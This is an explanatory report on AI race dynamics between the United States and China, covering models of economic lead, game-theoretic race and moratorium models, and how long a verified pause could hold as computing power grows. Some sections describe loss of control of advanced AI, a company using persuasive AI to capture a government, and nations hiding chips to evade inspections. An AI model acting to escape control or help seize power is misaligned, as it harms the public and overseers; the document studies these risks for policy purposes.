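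Expanding into space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically. Forethought is unsure whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could take almost all of the resources in space. If each country instead gained roughly in proportion to its economy, the expansion would preserve the leader's dominance but wouldn't create it.

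### When does an economic lead start to feed itself?

Head starts have often faded as others copied the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, models what would make an AI lead grow instead. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, AI adoption, and capital, including hardware.

A lead could reinforce itself through an intelligence explosion or through the economy. In the economic case, wider use of AI generates data and experience that improve it, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

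The economic loop doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Let c measure how strongly wider use improves AI, and d how strongly better AI widens its use. Left alone, the leads in quality and use would fade at rates m and n. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when:

c × d > m × n

If both leads fade at 20 percent a year, m × n is 0.04. If c and d are both 0.1, c × d is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, c × d is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so even a small initial lead grows. A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it may also protect the lead, because the richer side can afford to build more data centres.

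Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with initial advantages lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much each year as the follower's entire economy produced in ten years.

Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from wide ranges to explore what could happen, so these shares are not probabilities. The input for self-reinforcing technology ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so this choice of range alone puts one in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those, 1,942 (about 78 percent) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 percent). In this model, whether an intelligence explosion occurs matters far more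 than the length of the initial lead. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap only from 46 to 62 percent.

With an intelligence explosion, the gap between leader and follower took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. The follower loses most of its influence much earlier. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower started resisting once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of the more effective policy combined chip controls with limits on the leader's ability to build infrastructure. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent with one. When it failed in cases with an intelligence explosion, it delayed the gap by about a year.

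A rival could therefore lose its last good chance to change the outcome years before the leader became overwhelmingly rich. The model leaves out war, sabotage and loss of control, and it assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers. Even a very large economic lead need not give one nuclear power control over another, as America's wealth relative to Russia's shows.

### A small group could seize power first

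To take over a country, a group would have to overcome that country's courts, officials and armed forces, which is much easier than dominating every other state. A takeover could therefore close the window for coordination before any country had a decisive lead. Forethought suggests that it might even help produce such a lead. With obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, the new rulers could block the trade through which technology spreads, even if businesses or the public objected.

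The group could be a company rather than an army. Kokotajlo has suggested that a company with advanced AI might gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. The AI might only need to be very good at persuasion and politics, which is well short of superintelligence.

Automation would also weaken resistance to a takeover. Binder points out that governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives the public some leverage over its rulers. A state with robotic factories and weapons would need its people much less, and might resemble an oil state whose rulers can ignore their citizens. This effect would build over years as physical work became automated, while a coup that relied on AI inside the government could come earlier. Forethought doesn't estimate how long before a decisive national lead such a coup might occur.

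A seizure of power would not always close the window, because the new rulers could still negotiate with a rival and might find it easier to make quick concessions. But a group that had taken power to dominate the world would have little interest in an agreement that prevented it from doing so. Other countries would have less reason to trust its promises, because no independent court or legislature could hold it to them.

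### The leader could lose control of its own AI

A country cannot gain a decisive advantage from AI it does not control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore question whether an intelligence explosion would help the leading country. Rapid progress could put one country far ahead, but it would also leave less time to find out whether each new system was safe.

A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the capability of the most advanced AI with the highest level its developers can safely handle. Suppose developers can safely handle AI five levels beyond today's, safety research raises that limit by one level a year, and the most advanced AI improves by two levels a year. The AI would pass the limit in five years. If a race doubled the speed of AI progress while safety research continued at the same pace, it would pass the limit in 20 months.

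Supporters of racing reply that safety research would speed up too, because researchers would have better models to study and to use as assistants. If safety research also doubled in speed, the AI would pass the limit in 30 months, still half the original time. Racing avoids the problem in this example only if safety research eventually keeps up with AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think competition makes this less likely, because it encourages companies to use their human and AI labour on capability.

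If control fails during takeoff, it fails before any country has achieved dominance by the slow industrial route. Takeoff lasts 18 months in Gan's example, whereas Sytsma's hundredfold income gap takes about ten years to develop, so loss of control would come more than eight years earlier. This is only a rough comparison, because the figures come from different models. A decisive cyberattack could also come during takeoff.

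Loss of control could also come later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the first human-level AI might be safe but a more powerful successor might not be. People could gradually hand decisions over to AI because competitors who relied on it more kept winning, until society no longer responded to human wishes. Neither process has a clear date, and either could continue after one country had become dominant.

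### Dangerous models could spread beyond the parties' reach

An agreement between the United States and China works only if the two governments can control the technology it covers. Once a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the governments can forbid further releases but can't recall the copies. Theft could have the same effect if the thief passed the model on.

Dangerous capabilities could become publicly available long before any country has a decisive lead. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by about four months, a capability that became dangerous at the frontier in January could be public by May. The delay could be much longer if developers withheld the dangerous model.

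The spread of one model would close only part of the window for coordination. Governments could no longer keep its capabilities from terrorists or criminals, but they could still limit the chips that companies need to train stronger systems. That would become harder over time. An agreement based on inspecting large data centres would miss some dangerous projects once developers no longer needed such facilities.

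Copying reduces the danger that one country will dominate, but it increases the danger of powerful models being in more hands. Tighter security would slow their spread but make a decisive lead more likely.

### Early choices could harden

Some decisions may become almost irreversible without anyone intending it. If the first robot factories are in many countries, each generation of robots will tend to build the next in the same places. Governments that later wanted to limit automated industry would need all those countries to agree. Binder argues that countries would always be tempted to refuse, since one that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. By this reasoning, the easiest time to agree on limits is before the factories spread, which is also before industry could give anyone a decisive lead.

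Values can become fixed in a similar way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that careless development could lock in certain values and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been, even without a catastrophe. An AI system that governments and companies use everywhere might carry its designers' assumptions into law, education and the training of later systems. Each year of reliance would make change harder.

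Advanced AI could also make deliberate lock-in last much longer. Dictators die, and their successors often change course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or more. A conqueror could impose such an arrangement only after winning, but a coalition of leading states could agree to create one earlier. A mistake in the coalition's arrangement might be just as hard to correct.

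## When do rivals have reason to agree, according to race models?

Rivals have reason to agree on restraint when each fears a shared disaster more than it values the better odds of winning from racing. Game models formalize this condition. They seldom give dates, because inputs such as hostility and fear aren't measured in units of time, but several of their inputs tend to move in one direction as a race goes on. Governments doubt the danger early in a race, and by the late stages one side expects to win and the other cannot trust its promises. Whether there is a period in between when they could agree depends largely on whether fear of disaster grows faster than the leader's advantage.

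### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, since extended by other researchers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

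A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best given what the others do. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is:

s = lead / e (up to a maximum of 1)

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 percent. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions. A follower that catches up therefore makes the race more dangerous even if it never takes the lead.

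The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when capability and safety vary over the same range:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The zero comes from assuming that perfect safety is possible, so the comparisons matter more than the levels. Adding competitors usually increases the danger, which is a reason to worry about a race among several companies as well as one between two governments. More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities also adds to the danger, because a team takes more risks if it learns it is weak and cuts corners on safety if it learns its lead is small.

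### What changes when progress becomes predictable

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They use the word "decisiveness" for how surely a small lead wins the race, which is different from how much power the winner then has. If m is decisiveness, the leader's chance of winning is:

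P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the lead already accounts for each side's precautions. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88 percent chance at m = 10. The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners does little to improve a side's chance of winning when the outcome depends mostly on luck.

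Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, knowing a rival's progress becomes more dangerous than not knowing it at about m = 6. Inspections that reveal how close the rivals are could therefore slow a race, but could speed it up if decisiveness is high.

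The main historical case is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast how long a bomb would take. The government hid its results, raised spending to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944, and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The pattern fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in the meantime, which could explain much of the change.

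The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of guessing a rival's strength. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country sped up its missile production. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

### When restraint beats acceleration

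*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which two countries each make one choice: to keep a steady pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. When either country accelerates, it imposes the same expected loss on both.

Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances. A country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of finishing first. If the shared cost is 10, accelerating alone is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 10 = 70. The table gives a country's payoff for each combination:

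| Shared cost | Own choice | Rival keeps a steady pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Steady pace | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | **70** | **50** |
| 30 | Steady pace | **60** | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | **30** |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by holding back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost is 30, each country does better to match its rival, whether the rival holds back or accelerates, so the game is a coordination game. The change happens at a shared cost of 20, because that equals what a country gains by accelerating alone. Doing so raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing.

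With the same numbers, a country should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above 20 divided by the shared cost. That threshold is 67 percent at a cost of 30, 40 percent at 50 and 20 percent at 100. At a cost of 10, a country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will. The Center for American Progress argued before the US–China talks of September 2026 that a deal on the pace of AI requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. In this model a deal does require self-interest, but unless the shared cost is enormous, each side must also be fairly confident that the other will comply. Inspections could provide that confidence.

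### How much fear a moratorium needs

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races has a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses puts safety first and has no such risk. The pause is temporary, so one of the states still develops superintelligence eventually.

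The answer depends mainly on fear, meaning how bad a state thinks losing control would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well once its fear exceeds:

Fear needed = (a / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here a is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if both benefit equally. The symbol σ stands for technological uncertainty, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both paused. A similar formula gives the fear at which a state would pause even though its rival was racing. For two evenly matched states, the results are:

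| | Fear needed for a mutual pause | Fear needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if their fear is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. Uncertainty favors a pause because it reduces the gain from racing while the rival pauses. Doing so raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent in the first row, but only to 68 percent in the second.

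When one side has a large lead, it has more reason than the follower to agree to a pause. Suppose the leader would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both paused. It would then favor a mutual pause however little it feared losing control, because it would expect to win anyway. In a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the follower would favor the pause only if its fear of losing control were at least 3.7.

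Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is rising and that a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. These are good evidence of concern, but weak evidence that any government considers losing control 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The level of fear needed also depends heavily on the 15 percent risk from racing. If that risk were only 5 percent, the figure in the first row would rise to 2.9.

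### Too early and too late

Early in a race, rivals fail to agree because they doubt that they need to. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience with AI, and the Council thinks they are far less likely to accept limits on its development than they were to promise that humans would control nuclear weapons.

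This early stage shows signs of ending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in May that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's. Carnegie still thought a grand bargain unrealistic and undesirable, and recommended narrow talks. A government can accept that a risk is real and still think losing the race would be worse.

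Apart from this doubt, a distant finish makes restraint easier, because each side has more to lose from years of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues show this by having the two countries choose repeatedly until one reaches AGI. With a shared cost of 10, restraint is hopeless if the countries choose only once. But suppose they choose repeatedly, and each round without AGI gives a country a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 4 if it accelerates alone. If one breach ends the restraint for good, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below one half. If a round is the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond, a fast takeoff could push that chance above one half within a few rounds.

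Late in a race, rivals struggle to agree because promises are hard to trust. The political scientist Robert Powell described the general problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A state that is about to become stronger may want to offer concessions to a rival that could still hurt it, but once it is stronger it will want to stop making them. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the state is certain to want to break its promise. The rival foresees this and acts while it still can.

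Suppose that two states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and that the follower could secure 40 in total by acting now, such as by sabotage. Once the leader pulls ahead, it will leave the follower only 1 a year. If the leader pulls ahead after one year, the most the follower can get peacefully is 10 + 9 = 19, so it acts. If the leader pulls ahead after four years, it can hand over as much as 40 before the shift and 6 afterwards. That total of 46 is more than the follower would get by acting, so a peaceful bargain is possible and both sides can avoid the losses from a fight. By this logic, a fast takeoff can prevent a peaceful bargain even if the negotiators work quickly.

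Inspections don't solve this commitment problem. Powell separates such problems from informational ones, in which states hide or exaggerate their strength. Here both sides can know exactly who will be stronger and when, and that knowledge makes the promise worthless. Pausing both sides postpones the problem by keeping power from shifting, but the leader must still say how it will behave when the pause ends.

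### Is there a middle period?

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find a deal that is possible only in between. The follower gives up research on transformative AI, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

A deal to share knowledge can survive where cash payments would fail. A follower that accepts yearly payments falls behind until it is no longer a threat, and then the leader stops paying. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

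In one example from a race model, the two sides cooperate only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader prefers to race because it no longer fears being overtaken. This is called the Goldilocks effect. It arises when the stakes are high, discoveries come often and each one has a small chance of being the last. The benefits of everyday AI must also be large enough to keep a distant follower in the race, but not so large that neither side will stop. When those benefits are small, a wide gap ends the race because a follower with no hope of winning drops out.

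The two models differ on which side refuses an agreement when the lead is large. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader refuses because it would lose something by sharing discoveries. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a confident leader gives up very little under a moratorium, so the follower refuses instead. The terms of an agreement therefore affect both when it becomes impossible and which government has to be persuaded.

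With invented inputs, the formula for the moratorium shows how a middle period could open and close in a winner-takes-all race:

| Stage | Uncertainty (σ) | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Fear needed by both sides | Fear they feel | Could a pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 | No |
| Middle | 0.15 | 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Late | 0.10 | 90% | 3.7 | 2.5 | No |

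Fear grows fivefold, but agreement still becomes impossible because the lead has also grown and the path has become clearer. If fear in the middle stage had been 1.0 instead of 1.5, there would have been no period in which agreement was workable. That is a real possibility if most of the frightening progress comes in the last months of takeoff, as in Gan's 18-month example. The gap between the rivals would also widen fastest in those months, so they might pass through any middle range before either government noticed it.

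### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the middle period should be easier to find than this suggests. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a rival that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack or sabotage the project. An AI able to defeat every army would also be the worst kind to lose control of. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

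So in their view, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If a country gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Holding back could therefore make sense even if verification were far from perfect. (The paper prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice in every case.)

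They also describe a case in which a rational government would race. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the decision. But if the United States put its own risk of losing control at 1 percent, the agreement would have to cut the chance of China building one below 1 percent.

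The argument is therefore strongest against people who accept that superintelligence would be both powerful and hard to control. The split between the dominance and extinction doctrines suggests that much of the disagreement is about control. A government confident that it could control its AI would still have to fear an attack by its rival, though it might expect to deter one.

### Could a longer window be less stable?

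Most of these models treat time before the race ends as useful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long approach to AGI is the danger. States in this "pre-AGI zone" cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She suggests that faster development might steady relations if rivals could observe it, and that AGI might help by forecasting how each side would react in a crisis.

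In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, sees speed as the problem. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax safeguards if competitors do.

Kreps's argument depends on how long the ambiguity would otherwise last, and she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If each ambiguous year carried a 3 percent risk of a catastrophic crisis, the risk over 20 years would be 46 percent, and avoiding most of that might justify some haste. But cutting a three-year wait to one year would lower the risk only from about 9 percent to 3 percent. Six points is a small gain to weigh against the extra danger of a rushed takeoff, so the argument is considerably weaker if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are roughly right.

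It also depends on openness. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of data centres, but companies in a race have reasons to hide their best models. The work of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that openness reduces the risk while the outcome is uncertain but could increase it near the end of a close race. Acceleration would bring the rivals to that stage sooner. Her warning still applies to a long pause, because an agreement that gained ten years without making each side's activities visible could leave both governments in the situation she describes.

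### Would China accept second place?

Two governments that both want to slow down may still disagree about who stays ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. The paper proposes threatening to throttle China's AI development unless Beijing agrees to a mutual slowdown.

Beijing's public signals fit the first half of this argument. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. She draws the opposite lesson and wants the talks kept separate from economic competition, with existential risks not used as bargaining chips.

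In the moratorium model, a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning needs a fear of 3.7 before it will pause. That threshold would fall to 1.3 if the leader guaranteed the follower half the benefits of superintelligence. Chip restrictions that only widened the lead would raise the threshold, to 4.2 for a follower with almost no chance of winning. Pressure helps only if refusing would leave the follower worse off than agreeing, so the United States would have to withhold or lift the restrictions once China complied. Both the threat of restrictions and the offer to share benefits therefore depend on a promise by the stronger side, and China would have to judge whether the United States would keep it after winning the race.

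## How long can a pause agreement hold while computing power grows?

An agreement to pause AI development could fail within two years even if neither side cheats or improves its AI. As long as both countries keep building data centres, the later a secret programme starts, the less time it will need to catch up, so each government needs more monitoring to feel safe. In Gan's main example, that monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Plan A, the most detailed proposal for a pause, needs the pause to last five years. Whether a pause could last that long depends mainly on how many chips a cheating country could use, what monitoring costs, and whether the parties let computing power keep growing.

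### The terms of Plan A

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't expect it to happen. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

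*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario with two pauses. In the first, two countries stop all new training runs in 2029 while they set up inspections, though companies can keep running the models they already have. Development resumes in 2030 under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. It stops again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. The countries then spend about five years making AI trustworthy before allowing a careful move towards superintelligence.

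The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement relies on counting chips. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare the chips they have bought and sold, starting with companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power. Investigators can't trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because chips were smuggled or scrapped. Satellite images help them find half of the missing chips, and both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

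Inspectors also fit data centres with devices that show whether anyone is training a new model. After 2030, companies must publish almost all their research activity, while customers' use of AI stays private. Kokotajlo prefers publication to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could make a lot of progress between visits or disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research. If the research logs are public, rival companies can spot the disguised training too.

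The forecasters expect the first devices to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. On either estimate, someone would have to start building the devices before 2029 to have them ready when the agreement begins.

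### What could a country do with hidden chips?

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the scenario, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The project also examined what China could do with hidden chips in a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. Alexander says this programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

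Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power offers a rough check on that figure. A secret programme with 1 percent of the chips of an open national programme would work at a tenth of its speed. If the secret programme never obtained more chips, it would need about 14 years to make the progress that the open one could make in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff. It could go faster by using published research, but it would have to replace worn-out chips without being noticed.

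Kokotajlo adds that anyone who fears a small hidden programme should fear the current race even more. If 1 percent of the chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do so in months. A takeoff that depends heavily on computing power is slower and easier to police.

This argument is strongest while the open programmes are still improving, as they are in the scenario from 2030 to 2035, because a cheating country must then catch up with programmes that keep advancing. During the second pause, the open programmes stop improving for five years. The forecasters are also unsure of their estimate. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes their analysis of secret programmes as a best guess and recommends more research on it.

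### Why the response window shrinks

Gan considers a more dangerous form of cheating, in which a country secretly restarts its whole research programme. In this scenario, both countries have frozen their AI, with the leader at the Automated Coder level and the follower six months behind. They plan to pause for 36 months. Computing power still doubles every six months, because companies keep building data centres to serve customers.

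At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After 24 months, computing power has grown sixteenfold and the follower can do its own research four times as fast, which cuts the catch-up time to 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by less than a factor of four because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, which extra chips don't speed up in this model.

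An inspection schedule that works at first can therefore become useless. If the parties promise to detect any breach within ten months, the leader has two months to spare when the follower cheats on the first day. But a follower that cheats after a year catches up in 8.61 months, before the inspectors discover the breach.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

Gan works out when both countries would keep to an agreement by giving each a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling the outcome. If both pause or both race, they share control equally, so each can expect 3 unless there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe depends on how many countries are developing AI, and development costs more than waiting.

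| What the country does | Value if it survives | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, as does its rival | 3 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheats without a response | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races against its rival | 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival cheats | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gets 1.5 more from a mutual pause than from a race, but it could gain another 0.7 by cheating successfully. A country that catches its rival cheating would rather race than wait, so its threat to restart is credible.

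Monitoring must make cheating a bad bet. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a continuing breach, and let w be the response window in months. A cheating country escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). It will comply if:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This means that the chance of escape must be no higher than 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

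m ≥ 0.383 / w

But countries will sign only if monitoring costs them less than they gain from the pause. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m, so the most they will accept is:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
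|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement could fail even before month 18.9, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

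The monitoring in this example is weak. On the first day, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to detect a breach and would have only a 32 percent chance of detecting it in time. This makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government might reasonably refuse to stake its survival on those odds. Cutting the chance of a successful breach to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost the countries more than three times what they gain from the pause.

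### What moves the date?

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time and finds how long the agreement could last in each case:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
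| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The length of takeoff hardly matters here because Gan keeps the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time fixed. But a slower takeoff makes the pause less effective. After both countries comply for 36 months, the chance of catastrophe is 10.3 percent with a 36-month takeoff and 2.3 percent with an 18-month one.

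Shared safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires the follower to keep up, and inspectors check that it does, the risk during a joint pause falls by about a third. Each country then gains more from cooperating and less from cheating, and is willing to pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months is enough, and the agreement can hold for another six and a half months. The requirement would still be worthwhile if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27 percent.

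Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research gains more from new chips than one that relies on copying. When rivals are equal in both capability and computing power, either would take the lead as soon as it cheated. Gan therefore asks how large a secret lead would have to be to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, the agreement could never start. If it took 12 months, the agreement could last until month 12.4, and if it took a completed 18-month takeoff, until month 22.8.

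An unequal division of power can also shorten the agreement. If the leader would win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The last workable month would then fall from 18.9 to 10.8, or to 2.9 if the leader would win 60 percent.

### How far can we rely on these dates?

The 18.9 months depend on invented payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed risks. With the much higher risks from the paper's takeoff scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, countries fear a race less and gain less from avoiding it, so the agreement can hold only until month 0.1. These examples show that growing computing power shortens the response window.

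The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. In the main example, enough monitoring uses up more than half of what each country gains from the pause on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate that devices would add at most 1 percent to the price of a data centre. But the devices would monitor only known sites, and finding hidden ones would also require intelligence work. Inspections could also expose military or commercial secrets, and the model leaves out that kind of harm.

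By Gan's equations, monitoring a five-year pause would need to cost about a sixth of the amount in the main example, with the other assumptions unchanged. By the end of the pause, the response window would be little more than a month, so a government that took a month to restart its programme would have almost no time to investigate or deliberate.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins something important by overtaking the leader during the pause. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes, but the leader restarts with far more computing power and still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore help the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack that disabled the leader's data centres. If only reaching TED-AI first matters, the agreement could last longer.

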